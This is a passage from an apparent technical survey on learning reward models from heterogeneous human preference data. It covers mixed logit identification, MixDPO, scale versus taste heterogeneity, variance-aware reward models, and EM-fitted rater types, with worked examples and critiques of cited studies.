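An analyst should also avoid asking a rater the same question twice, because a rater who remembers the first answer will repeat it, and the formulas will count this as a strong preference. Shirali and colleagues' joint model can instead learn from comparisons on different prompts and predict how a rater would answer if one were repeated with independent noise.

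### Choices among three answers

Suppose raters choose the best of three answers, two of which have identical features while the third differs by x. The chance of picking the third is

E[exp(x·β) / (2 + exp(x·β))].

Suppose a rater chooses among three answers, two of which have the same features, and let x be the difference between the third answer's features and theirs. The probability of choosing the third answer has a nonzero second derivative at x = 0. For two features, such as brevity and caution, the cross-derivative is 2/27 times E[β₁β₂], where β₁ and β₂ are the rater's weights on those features. A single choice among three answers therefore carries information about the second moments of the weights, even when the data are anonymous. Bajari and colleagues' theorem covers this case.

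The table compares the three kinds of data for an answer that has one more unit of a feature than its rivals. In the second and third rows, half the raters have the positive coefficient and half have the negative one.

| Coefficients | Wins against one rival | Same rater picks it in two comparisons | Chosen over two identical rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| +1 and −1 | 50% | 30% | 37% |
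| +10 and −10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Some developers already collect such data but discard the useful part. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports that the team that trained OpenAI's InstructGPT asked raters to rank several answers to a prompt, then converted each ranking into all its pairs. Under a logit, each rater's pairs follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. If the developer pools the pairs without recording which ranking they came from, none of the even moments of the preference distribution can be recovered.

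Models can be trained on choices among more than two answers without a new training pipeline. Tang and Feng fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with losses for picking the best answer in a set and for ranking the top few, and the resulting models outperformed competitive baselines on two standard benchmarks. Their method gives everyone the same reward function, so it doesn't estimate a mixing distribution.

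Estimates from three-way choices depend more on the noise assumption than estimates from linked labels do. The logit assumes that each answer's noise is independent, even when two answers are nearly identical. If indifferent raters treat the two similar answers as one, they pick the third answer 50% of the time. The table shows that an analyst who trusts the logit would then conclude that these raters have coefficients of ±10. Developers can reduce this risk by asking raters to choose among clearly different answers and by checking the estimated spread against linked labels.

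Allen and Rehbeck's *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* relaxes the assumption somewhat by showing how to identify moments of the coefficients in a general class of choice models without knowing the distribution of the noise. But the noise must be independent of the coefficients, and each feature may affect only the appeal of its own option. Copies violate the second condition if raters group two answers together because their features are similar.

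### A feature that everyone likes

Anonymous pairs can also identify the mixing distribution if at least one coefficient has the same sign for every rater. The earlier examples relied on replacing raters with their opposites, or on opposite raters cancelling out. If every rater prefers correct answers, no rater has an opposite in the population, because that person would prefer wrong answers.

In the first of the two earlier populations, 60% of raters like brevity and 40% dislike it. In the second, 20% like it and the rest are indifferent. If all raters also value correctness equally, and the briefer answer is more correct by an amount worth 2 units of utility, it wins 78.9% of comparisons in the first population and 90.1% in the second. Raters who dislike brevity now have to weigh that dislike against correctness, so their choices differ from those of indifferent raters.

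Econometricians have long used such restrictions for binary choices. Ichimura and Thompson, whose work Bajari and colleagues discuss, assume that one coefficient is positive for everyone and that the features vary without limit, so they don't have to specify the noise distribution. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) fixes one coefficient at 1 and allows a narrower range of features, but needs conditions on how often extreme coefficients occur. Iaria and Wang's conditions instead involve average utilities that vary over a continuous range, for instance because product quality changes from market to market.

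A developer could look for a feature of this kind, and factual accuracy on questions with known answers is a reasonable candidate. But the assumption that nobody has the opposite taste can fail, because some raters prefer a pleasant falsehood or can't recognise an error. Anonymous pairs alone may not reveal how many such raters there are. Labels linked by rater don't require this assumption.

### How quickly data reveal the distribution

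Even when the mixing distribution is identified, it is hard to estimate from finite data. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (Escanciano, 2016) proves that, under the conditions of the identification theorem, no estimator of the mixing distribution's cumulative distribution function or quantiles can converge at the usual rate, at which quadrupling the data halves the error.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of raters who dislike brevity. This share is the average across raters of a function that equals 1 when a rater's coefficient on brevity is negative and 0 when it is positive. To estimate the share at the usual rate of convergence, the developer would have to write this function as a weighted combination of choice probabilities. But logit choice probabilities change smoothly with the coefficient, so no such combination can reproduce the jump at zero.

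The same reasoning applies to the mean coefficient if an analyst assumes nothing about the mixing distribution. A weighted combination of choice probabilities is a bounded function of β, so it cannot equal β everywhere. It is also analytic, meaning that its values on any interval determine it everywhere, so it cannot equal β even over a limited range. The mean is identified by the slope at zero, but a slope at a single point is harder to estimate than an average over all the data.

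Higher moments are harder to estimate. Allen and Rehbeck note that the error in a moment of order M depends on how well an analyst can estimate derivatives of order M. If we measure the win rates at differences of 0.5 and 1, each with a standard error of one percentage point, and estimate the derivatives from them, the standard error is 0.08 for the mean and 1.4 for the third moment, excluding the error from using such wide steps. Anyone who infers the spread of tastes from anonymous pairs by assuming normality relies on that third moment.

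Comparison data reveal very little about fine detail in the mixing distribution, because logistic noise blurs it. Suppose a shared feature shifts everyone's utility by a known amount, and the density of the remaining utility differences has a regular ripple. A ripple with peaks 4 units apart keeps 7% of its height in the slope of the curve of win rate against that shift, and one with peaks 2 units apart keeps 0.1%. Detecting the finer ripple takes nearly 5,000 times as many comparisons.

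These difficulties grow with the number of features. *A Simple Nonparametric Approach to Estimating the Distribution of Random Coefficients* (Fox, Kim and Yang, 2016) fixes a grid of possible coefficients and estimates only the share of people at each point. The method is computationally attractive, and the paper gives conditions under which the estimated distribution converges to the true one. But with ten values per coefficient, the grid has 100 points for two features, 100,000 for five and 10 billion for ten. With the 2,880 features in Aouad and colleagues' simulation, the distribution of coefficients has about 4 billion distinct third moments.

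An analyst who assumes a shape with a fixed number of parameters, such as a normal distribution in a few directions, can usually recover the ordinary rate. Linked labels make that assumption safer because the analyst can compare how often raters make the same kind of choice twice with how often the fitted distribution predicts they should. With anonymous pairs, a fitted distribution can match every win rate and still give a badly wrong estimate of how much the raters disagree.

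## Is it enough to let the strength of preference vary?

A developer who cannot estimate a full distribution of tastes can let just one number vary across raters. In MixDPO, by Imai and colleagues, all raters share a reward function, and only the preference strength, the positive multiplier on reward differences, is random. This makes training barely slower than with DPO. But raters who want different things differ in more than preference strength, and such a model can fit their comparisons well while misdescribing the raters.

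### How MixDPO works

For one comparison, let u be the log ratio of policy to reference for the chosen answer, minus the same log ratio for the rejected answer. DPO minimises −log σ(λu), with the same λ for every comparison. MixDPO replaces λ with a random positive strength s and minimises

−log E[σ(s·u)],

averaged over the comparisons. The optimiser adjusts the distribution of s and the policy together.

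In the lognormal version, s = exp(μ + τz) with z standard normal, and the average is taken over 16 random draws. In the gamma version, s follows a gamma distribution with shape k and rate ν, and the average has a closed form. For positive u, the logistic function equals 1 − exp(−su) + exp(−2su) − …, and the gamma average of exp(−nsu) is (ν/(ν + nu))ᵏ. Therefore

E[σ(s·u)] = 1 − (ν/(ν + u))ᵏ + (ν/(ν + 2u))ᵏ − …

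This kind of alternating sum is a Lerch transcendent. Imai and colleagues cut the series off at 1,000 terms, with an error of about 0.00002.

Training took 1.02 times as long as DPO with the lognormal version, which uses simulation, and 1.1 times as long with the gamma version, which uses an exact formula. Quadrature would probably have worked better than either, since the integral has only one dimension.

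The gradient of the lognormal version, which Imai and colleagues call unbiased, is unbiased for the 16-draw loss. That loss contains the log of a simulated average, so it differs slightly from the loss they set out to minimise. The difference hardly matters here, since it is about 0.005 or less at the starting values when the log ratios are 10 apart in either direction.

### What the experiments found

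Imai and colleagues used three preference datasets. PRISM has more than 1,500 raters and includes prompts about values and controversies. Community Alignment has 3,196 raters from several cultures, though the experiments used only the English examples. Imai and colleagues treat Anthropic HH, which has about 115 raters and concerns helpfulness and harmlessness, as the comparatively homogeneous case. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B on each dataset for one pass over about 55,000 comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each policy's answers to 425 test prompts with those of the fine-tuned model that training started from. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each policy won.

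| Dataset and model | DPO | Lognormal MixDPO | Gamma MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

Five of the twelve differences from DPO are statistically significant. Three are gains with Pythia, by both versions on PRISM and by the gamma version on Community Alignment. The other two are the gamma version's large losses on Anthropic HH. On Community Alignment, every Pythia policy lost to its own starting model more often than it won.

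The gains also look fragile. An appendix to the same paper reports another set of win rates, in which DPO scores 58.7% on PRISM with Pythia instead of 51.1%. In that set, the lognormal gain falls from 8.5 points to 2.3, and the gamma gain from 11.2 to 5.3. A lognormal distribution that Imai and colleagues fixed in advance scored 63.5%, while the one they trained at their preferred learning rate scored 61.0%. The gain in that case therefore didn't come from learning how much preference strength varies.

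*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* includes an independent test of the lognormal version of MixDPO on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, MixDPO won between 48% and 50% of comparisons with DPO, and no result differed significantly from an even split. The test used one random seed, a reward model as judge and settings that had not been tuned exhaustively. HelpSteer3 may also contain less disagreement than PRISM, so the test doesn't rule out a gain on PRISM.

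Imai and colleagues also measured the preference margin, the log probability of the rater's chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. On PRISM with Pythia, both versions raised the average margin over DPO across demographic groups and types of conversation. But the MixDPO loss can widen margins without making the policy agree with raters more often. DPO with λ = 0.1 needs a log-ratio gap of 22 to predict a 90% win rate, while the gamma version at its starting values needs 29. The share of comparisons in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher score would be a better test of agreement.

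In training, Imai and colleagues limited each prompt and its answer to a combined 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so raters' disagreements about long answers had little influence on the resulting policies.

### A flatter curve, but still one ranking

Whatever the distribution of s, E[σ(s·u)] rises with u and equals one half when u is zero. For a single pair of answers, the best-fitting u is therefore positive exactly when the first answer wins more than half its comparisons. In the earlier two-type example, MixDPO would favour the answer with negative average utility, as the pooled model does. It also gives Ines and Wei the same ranking, although one wants short answers and the other wants cautious ones. Imai and colleagues concede this limit.

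Letting the strength of preference vary changes how much each comparison influences training. In DPO, the derivative of the loss with respect to u has size λσ(−λu). With λ = 0.1, this is 0.05 when the policy is undecided and 0.099 when the policy favours the rejected answer by a gap of 50. In the gamma version at its starting values, the sizes are 0.060 and 0.029, so a label that strongly contradicts the policy has less influence than one about which the policy is undecided.

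This makes MixDPO more tolerant of labelling mistakes, which could improve a policy even if all raters had the same preference strength. It could also hurt raters with minority preferences. Imai and colleagues say that their method downweights weakly expressed preferences and preserves strong signals, but the loss contains no measure of how strongly a rater felt. If a policy already follows the majority, the loss gives a firm dissenting label the same reduced weight as a careless mistake.

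The variance of s is not a reliable measure of disagreement either. If we double every strength and halve every log-ratio gap, the loss stays the same, and a sufficiently flexible policy can make that adjustment. Only the spread relative to the mean is unaffected by this rescaling. For a gamma distribution, the variance is the squared mean divided by k, so halving the mean cuts the variance by three quarters even if the relative spread stays the same.

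Imai and colleagues report that the gamma distribution reached a lower variance on Anthropic HH than on the other datasets, which they interpret as a sign of more uniform preferences. Its mean was also lower. If the model had become DPO with a suitable fixed strength, the win rate should not have fallen by 11 and 17 points. One possible cause is the lower mean, which has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty and lets the policy move further from the reference.

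MixDPO also averages over s separately for each comparison, as if the rater drew a new strength every time, so the variation it finds could come from differences between raters, differences between prompts or lapses of attention. PRISM contains rater identifiers, so a developer could instead multiply together the probabilities of each rater's choices and then average over s, as in the mixed logit for linked data. The integral would still be one-dimensional.

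### Can choices separate strength from taste?

Choice modellers have argued over this question for years. One claim is that much apparent variation in taste is variation in scale: some people choose more randomly than others, so all their weights are smaller in the same proportion. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007 working paper, published in *Marketing Science* in 2010) combined this scale effect with normally distributed tastes and tested the result on ten sets of choices, about subjects from medical tests to pizza delivery.

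A model with varying scale beat the usual normal mixed logit in all ten datasets on two criteria that penalise extra parameters. In three of them, the best model let only scale vary. The models with varying scale better described people who care almost exclusively about one feature and people whose choices look nearly random. Scale alone accounted for more of the improvement in fit when people chose medical tests or mobile phones than when they chose pizzas or holidays. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that scale matters more for complicated choices.

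In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose agree that scale probably varies but reject the claim that these models measure it. Choice probabilities depend on the product of scale and taste. Multiplying a normally distributed taste by a lognormally distributed scale gives a more flexible distribution than the normal, which can improve the fit whether or not some people choose more randomly than others.

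Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, apply the criticism to models in which only scale varies, which is the structure of MixDPO. They argue that if such a model fits better than an ordinary logit, the data contain some variation that the scale parameter can absorb, but this variation is not necessarily in scale.

In the example with two rater types, one type assigned the three answers rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other assigned them 1, 2 and 4. The types don't differ in scale, because they agree on the gap between the first two answers and disagree only on the third. No ordinary logit can match their three pooled win rates, but a model with one shared reward and a random strength can, if the strength has a standard deviation of about 13% of its mean. An analyst with unlimited anonymous comparisons of these answers would find that this model fits perfectly,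 and could wrongly conclude that the raters differ only in strength of preference.

Linked labels can settle part of the dispute because they show how raters' weights vary together. If only strength of preference varied, all weights would rise and fall in proportion. Ines, Tom and Wei put weights of 2, 2 and 0 on brevity and 0, 1 and 4 on caution. The correlation between the two weights is −0.97, but it would be +1 if only strength varied. Hess and Train recommend estimating a mixed logit with a full covariance matrix when the data allow it, because it includes variation in scale along with every other pattern of correlation.

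Even a full mixed logit cannot separate strong feelings from careful judgement, so averaging its utilities may give extra weight to people who merely make fewer mistakes.

Hess and Rose do not extend their main criticism to models that tie scale to observed characteristics or to models that use measurements besides choices. Recent reward models include examples of both.

### Strength that depends on a rater's profile

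In Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, the choice probability is σ(s(p)·Δ), where Δ is the reward difference and s(p) depends on a rater's profile p, such as age, education and familiarity with language models:

s(p) = ψ₀(p) + γ · ψ(p).

The coefficient on ψ₀ is fixed at one. Without the ψ₀ term, doubling γ and halving all the rewards would leave every choice probability unchanged. For this term to fix the scale of the rewards, ψ₀ must not be a weighted sum of the features in ψ, because changing γ could then make up for any rescaling. Liu and colleagues state only the weaker condition that ψ₀ must not be zero everywhere.

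The log likelihood is concave in the reward weights for fixed γ and in γ for fixed reward weights, but generally not in both together. Liu and colleagues therefore alternate between gradient steps for the two. They prove that the method converges if it starts close enough to the true parameter values and the two sets of parameters interact weakly, and they derive confidence intervals that allow for the uncertainty in γ.

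The model was fitted to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using 2,048 features from a frozen language model. Raters aged 55 to 64 had an estimated strength 0.283 above the baseline age group, while fluent English added only 0.009. Raters who were unsure whether they had used language models directly had an estimated strength 0.079 below their baseline. The intervals around these estimates are very narrow, but they are calculated as if the comparisons were independent. Since 1,500 raters supplied about 28 comparisons each on average, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

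Liu and colleagues call s(p) "rationality". This name can mislead, because a low value can also mean that a group's preferences differ from the shared reward. Suppose the shared reward gives equal weight to brevity and caution, and one group gives them weights of 3 and −3. If feature differences are independent standard normal draws, this group's choices are unrelated to the shared reward. The best-fitting strength for the group is then zero, so its members appear to choose at random, even though each chooses very consistently.

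The model allows s(p) to be negative, so it can represent a group whose preferences are the reverse of everyone else's. But every group must still have either the same ranking or its exact reverse.

### Variance that depends on the answer

A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation v, so that a divisive answer can have a larger spread than a bland one. If the two utilities are independent normal draws, the first answer wins with probability

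Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(v₁² + v₂²)).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves this probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to the means. A convention could fix the scale and the constant. But when a prompt has only two answers, its single win rate cannot determine a mean difference and two variances. For example, if the two means are equal, the win rate is one half whatever the variances are.

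Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two labels for each answer, which record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of raters put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% put it above 0 and 50% still put it above 1, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In general, with z₁ and z₂ the normal quantiles of the two shares and t₁ and t₂ the thresholds,

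v = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + v·z₁.

The proof requires the share of utilities above each threshold. But Fang and colleagues took a single score for each answer from an external reward model or a judge, such as a language model, and compared it with two thresholds. This gives a yes or no for each threshold, not a share of raters. The fitted variance may therefore reflect how hard it is for the network to predict the judge's score, rather than how much people disagree. The method improved both the reward models and the policies trained on them across four datasets with split votes, but this doesn't show that it recovered the spread of human preferences. Asking several raters to grade each answer would come much closer to what the proof requires.

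Unlike MixDPO, the Gaussian model allows two answers with the same mean utility to have different win rates against a third. But the answer with the higher mean utility always wins more than half the time, so the model cannot produce a Condorcet cycle. It also draws the two utilities independently, whereas a rater who likes one cautious answer will usually like another.

### Noise that depends on the prompt

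*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* divides reward differences by a scale q that varies with the prompt, because some questions are harder to judge than others. For extra information, it uses raters' reports of how much better the chosen answer was, on a scale from 1 to 3. These reports are informative. In an audit of HelpSteer3, the experimenters held out one rater at a time and kept the cases where the others agreed. The held-out rater sided with the others 96.4% of the time when the others had reported weak preferences, and every time when they had reported strong ones. But the audit cannot show whether a strong report reflects a larger reward difference or less noise.

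The training method turns each reported strength into a required margin m and uses (Δ − m)/q in place of Δ in the logistic loss. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* proves exactly when known margins would determine q. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a margin of 1. If we add the first two values of (Δ − m)/q and subtract the third, the reward differences cancel and −1/q remains. If the margin between A and C is 2 instead, the margins cancel too, and q could be anything. The margins determine q only if they fail to cancel around some loop of comparisons. Even then, finding q requires the values of (Δ − m)/q, which the labels do not reveal directly.

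If we exclude records that compare an answer with itself, none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 meet the condition, and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 do. The method therefore fits one small network that predicts q from features of the prompt, keeps q between one half and two, and fixes its geometric mean at one. These restrictions make the scale easier to estimate, but they don't show that it measures noise in raters' judgements. In a constructed example, two prompts get different scales only because the lengths of their answers vary by different amounts.

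The fitted scale can still be useful. The strongest version of the method also divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 800 test prompts, it won 65.3% of comparisons with DPO, while the same method with a constant scale won 56.6%. The fitted scale changes how much each comparison influences the policy. But for any one prompt it divides everyone's reward differences by the same number, so Ines and Wei still share a ranking.

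## Is a small number of rater types easier to fit?

A model with a few rater types is easier to compute than a continuous mixed logit because it replaces the integral with a sum over K types. It also lets two raters rank answers in opposite orders, which a shared reward with varying preference strength cannot do. Developers can fit the model by training ordinary reward models several times, but finding the right types is harder.

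Suppose type k makes up a share η_k of raters and has reward function r_k. The probability of all of rater i's choices is

P_i = Σ_k η_k ∏ₜ σ(Δ_kit),

where Δ_kit is type k's reward for the answer that the rater chose in comparison t, minus its reward for the rejected answer. The sum is exact, so there is no simulation bias.

### Expectation–maximisation

If developers knew each rater's type, they could fit a separate reward model to each group. Expectation–maximisation (EM) starts from a guess at the rewards and shares, then repeats three steps:

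1. For each rater, compute the probability of belonging to each type, γ_ik = η_k ∏ₜ σ(Δ_kit) / P_i.
2. Set each share η_k to the average of γ_ik over raters.
3. Refit each type's reward model to all the comparisons, giving rater i's comparisons the weight γ_ik.

Suppose three raters each judge ten pairs of answers, one short and one cautious, and pick the short answer 9, 6 and 2 times. We start with two equally common rater types. The first type's reward is 1 higher for the short answer than for the cautious one, and the second type's is 1 lower. The first type picks the short answer 73.1% of the time and the second 26.9%. Each choice of the short answer multiplies the odds that a rater belongs to the first type by 0.731/0.269, or 2.72, and each choice of the cautious answer divides them by the same number.

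| Short answers picked | Odds of the first type | Probability of the first type |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | e⁸ to 1 | over 99.9% |
| 6 of 10 | e² to 1 | 88.1% |
| 2 of 10 | e⁻⁶ to 1 | 0.2% |

The first type's new share is the average of the last column, 62.8%. Its weighted rate of short choices is

(0.9997 × 9 + 0.881 × 6 + 0.002 × 2) / (10 × 1.883) = 0.759,

so its new reward difference is log(0.759/0.241), or 1.15. The same calculation gives −1.14 for the second type. In the next round, the middle rater's probability of belonging to the first type rises to 94%. It settles at about 98%, with reward differences of 1.1 and −1.3.

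The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, because of the variational bound introduced in the discussion of computation. With a finite number of types, the best approximating distribution for a rater is exactly γ_i, so step 1 makes the bound equal to the log likelihood. Steps 2 and 3 then raise the bound. Step 3 only needs to improve the weighted fit, not reach the optimum.

A simpler version assigns each rater entirely to the most likely type. This "hard" assignment exaggerates differences when raters make few comparisons. Suppose all raters are indifferent between short and long answers, and each chooses between the two three times. Hard assignment puts those who happened to pick more short answers in one group and the rest in the other. The first group will have picked short answers about 75% of the time and the second about 25%, although nobody has a preference. With 28 comparisons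 per rater, about the average in PRISM, the split is still 57% to 43%. The soft version avoids this error when there are enough raters, because it allows for chance in each rater's choices.

### What stays easy and what does not

Step 3 uses the usual reward-model loss with a weight on each comparison. Developers can shuffle the comparisons and train in batches, because the product over a rater's choices appears only in step 1, which requires scores but no gradients. Step 3 can also use the DPO loss. If the features are frozen, each refit is a weighted logistic regression with a concave log likelihood.

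The whole problem is still not concave. With the three raters above, suppose both types start with the pooled reward difference, log(17/13), or 0.27. Every rater is then equally likely to belong to either type, so both refits use the same weights and return 0.27. EM stays at this point, even though two distinct types fit better. EM also gets stuck if developers start with K identical copies of a language model and nothing else distinguishes them. Developers need to give each type a different starting guess, and the choice of guesses can change the final types.

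*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) also maximises a variational bound instead of the likelihood, on the grounds that maximising the likelihood directly gives very unstable gradients. Its bound assigns a type to each comparison rather than to each rater, and the type probabilities can depend on the prompt. Differences between prompts can therefore be mistaken for differences between raters, as in MixDPO.

Choosing the number of types, K, is also difficult. Adding a type never lowers the best achievable likelihood on the training data, so developers need data from other raters to choose K. They need enough comparisons to fit each type, too. If a type makes up 15% of raters, it accounts for about 7,200 of 48,000 comparisons.

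Training a separate model for each type takes a lot of memory and computation. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, report that memory grows in proportion to the number of types and computation grows at least as fast, since more types may need more rounds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors, where one DPO run took about 15 minutes. If each of four types needs one run in each of five rounds, training takes about five hours. At two bytes per weight, the four models take up about 56 gigabytes.

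Extra rater types add far fewer parameters to train when they share most of the network. *MiCRo* (2025) freezes a 3-billion-parameter reward model and trains K linear outputs on top, so each extra type adds only one list of weights. A second network sets how much each output counts in a given context. The experiments used pairs built from ratings on separate criteria, so they tested whether the mixture could recover those criteria rather than groups of people.

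### What the experiments found

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the first of the two best-known applications to language models, used hard assignment. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters, with prompts giving the groups contrasting preferences. Each group had 30 raters for training and 10 for testing. The fitting method sorted every rater into the correct group by the fourth round, with similar results on three datasets.

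The groups in that experiment were the same size, so it does not show whether EM can find a small minority, the case where a pooled model does worst. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, the pooled reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% with equal groups to 42%.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a policy on the two fitted rewards, with an objective that protects the worse-off group. Averaged across both groups in the three datasets, this policy won 56.9% of comparisons with the starting model, while a policy trained on one pooled reward from equal groups won 54.0%. They used only 50 prompts, which gives each of the six win rates a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Aouad and colleagues later adapted the same fitting method to compare it with their own estimator of average preferences.

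Chidambaram and colleagues used soft assignment in EM-DPO, which trains a policy for each type directly. One of their datasets simulates 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 questions according to their country's polling results. The other simulates three personalities who choose between descriptive phrases. Two of the personalities have exactly opposite tastes, and each simulated person makes only one choice. The table gives the average accuracy across groups, using the policy that suited each group best.

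| Method | Four countries | Three personalities |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone, with DPO | 73.0% | 57.0% |
| EM-DPO with choices between two options | 73.5% | 57.2% |
| EM-DPO with choices among three options | not tested | 60.1% |
| Separate policies for the true groups | 74.0% | 74.8% |

On the country data, using each rater's true country raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so EM had little to gain. Each group's accuracy comes from 256 test examples, with a standard error of almost three points. EM-DPO produced larger preference margins than the policies trained on the true groups, which Chidambaram and colleagues take as a sign that it found further structure within countries. But the margins may be larger only because EM-DPO's five rounds of training moved the policies further from the starting model.

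The personality results fit the theory of identification better. With one anonymous choice between two options per person, EM-DPO did no better than a single policy. With choices among three options, it closed only about a sixth of the gap to policies trained on the true groups. Even when the data identify the types in principle, EM-DPO recovered them poorly with this much data and training.

The same experiments show how uncertain the choice of K can be. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types for both datasets because margins peaked at four or rose only slightly beyond it. But the personality data had three types, and accuracy showed no trend with K. Picking the best of K policies for each group also favours a larger K, because more policies give each group more chances of a good match.

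There is less evidence from real raters. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two groups, using a numerical profile learned from each person's choices rather than EM. A pooled reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two group models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. All three were barely better than chance, and the gains are hard to interpret because the paper does not report the pooled model's accuracy separately for each group. One group may just be easier to predict.

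*RE-PO* (2025) uses EM to estimate each rater's reliability instead of their type. It assumes one correct ranking and computes the probability that each label agrees with it. A rater's reliability is the average of these probabilities over their labels. This helps find careless raters, but it also treats a consistent rater with minority tastes as unreliable.

In robotics, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) fits a reward model for each cluster of users with a variant of EM called "leaky EM". It then scores the same stored robot data with each reward model and trains one policy per cluster, so the additional policies don't require more data.

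### When do win rates identify the types?

Shirali and colleagues object that EM lacks guarantees and that identifying rater types requires further assumptions. EM never lowers the likelihood, but that does not ensure it finds the best fit. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) answer, for two types, the separate question of whether the best fit is unique.

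In a model with two rater types, each item has a separate score for each type. If there are at least five items and the analyst knows the exact win rate for every pair, but not which labels came from the same rater, the win rates provably almost always determine both sets of scores and each type's share of raters. They leave open only which type to call the first.

Four items are too few because they give only six win rates for seven unknowns. After fixing one score per type at zero, the unknowns are three scores for each of the two types and one share. Five items give ten equations, one for each win rate, in nine unknowns. Having more equations than unknowns does not by itself rule out a second solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite the equations as polynomials. They prove that if one suitable set of values gives a unique solution, almost all sets do, and they check one set with algebra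 software. Each item after the fifth adds equations that are linear in its two unknown scores.

"Generically identifiable" means identifiable for almost all rewards and type shares. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible values, like a line in a plane, so values drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception. In one exception, two equally common types give the first two items the rewards (c, c) and (−c, −c) and all other items zero, which makes every win rate 50%. The rewards (c, −c) and (−c, c) produce the same win rates, even though raters in the first population agree that the two items are equally good and raters in the second disagree about which is better.

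Two types with exactly opposite rewards are an exception, even when their shares differ. As in the earlier brevity example, replacing pairs of opposed raters with indifferent ones gives another two-type population with the same win rates.

The exceptions have zero volume, and real groups will rarely be exact opposites, but nearly opposite groups are still hard to identify from win rates. Win rates change smoothly with the scores, so two nearly opposite types produce almost the same win rates as one type plus many indifferent raters. The closer a population is to an exception, the more data it takes to distinguish these two mixtures. The theorem gives no bound on the amount of data or computation needed and does not cover three or more types.

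It also does not suit ordinary reward-model data. Zhang and colleagues assume that raters compare all ten pairs from the same five items, but reward-model data often contain only two answers to each prompt, in which case developers have to use features to connect prompts.

Earlier results needed more information from each rater. According to Zhang and colleagues, Oh and Shah's 2014 method requires several comparisons known to come from the same type, and further conditions on the scores. Zhao, Piech and Xia's 2016 results concern raters who rank the whole list, and their argument uses at least three comparisons from the same type. With three comparisons, there is usually only one way to split the table of joint probabilities into a sum of K separate types, whereas with two there are usually many. Developers who keep rater identifiers have this kind of information whenever raters label at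 least three pairs.

### Fixing the candidates and estimating their shares

Fitting the model with EM is hard because it must estimate the types' rewards as well as their shares. The fixed-grid method mentioned earlier avoids this by estimating only the shares of a list of candidate coefficient vectors. In *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Nonparametric Distributions*, Bajari, Fox and Ryan (2007) point out that the choice probabilities are then linear in the unknown shares. In *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) develop the method as a linear regression in which the shares cannot be negative and must sum to one. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

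Suppose the candidate weights on brevity are −3, 0 and 1. The table gives the chance that each kind of rater picks the briefer answer, and the win rate in the population.

| Difference in brevity | Weight −3 | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4.7% | 50% | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| 2 units | 0.2% | 50% | 88.1% | 59.1% |

Each row gives one equation. For example, the first is

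0.047·s₁ + 0.5·s₂ + 0.731·s₃ = 0.525,

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three shares. Together with the requirement that the shares sum to one, the two rows give 20%, 30% and 50%. With more win rates than unknowns, the regression finds the shares that fit them best.

The estimated shares are sensitive to small errors in the win rates. With 2,500 comparisons, a sampling error of one percentage point is typical. If the first win rate were 53.5% instead of 52.5%, the estimated shares would be 13%, 45% and 41%.

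Convexity does not solve the identification problem either. If we add a fourth candidate with a weight of 3, we can replace the 30% who are indifferent with 15% at −3 and 15% at 3 without changing either win rate, so the regression has many equally good solutions. The answer was unique with three candidates because we had assumed that nobody had a weight of 3.

Linked data can distinguish these populations. For each rater, we compute the probability of all their choices under each candidate, then choose the shares that maximise the log likelihood. The log likelihood is concave in the shares because each rater's probability is linear in them. EM can find the shares using only steps 1 and 2, without the refitting. It converges to the global maximum if every candidate starts with a positive share.

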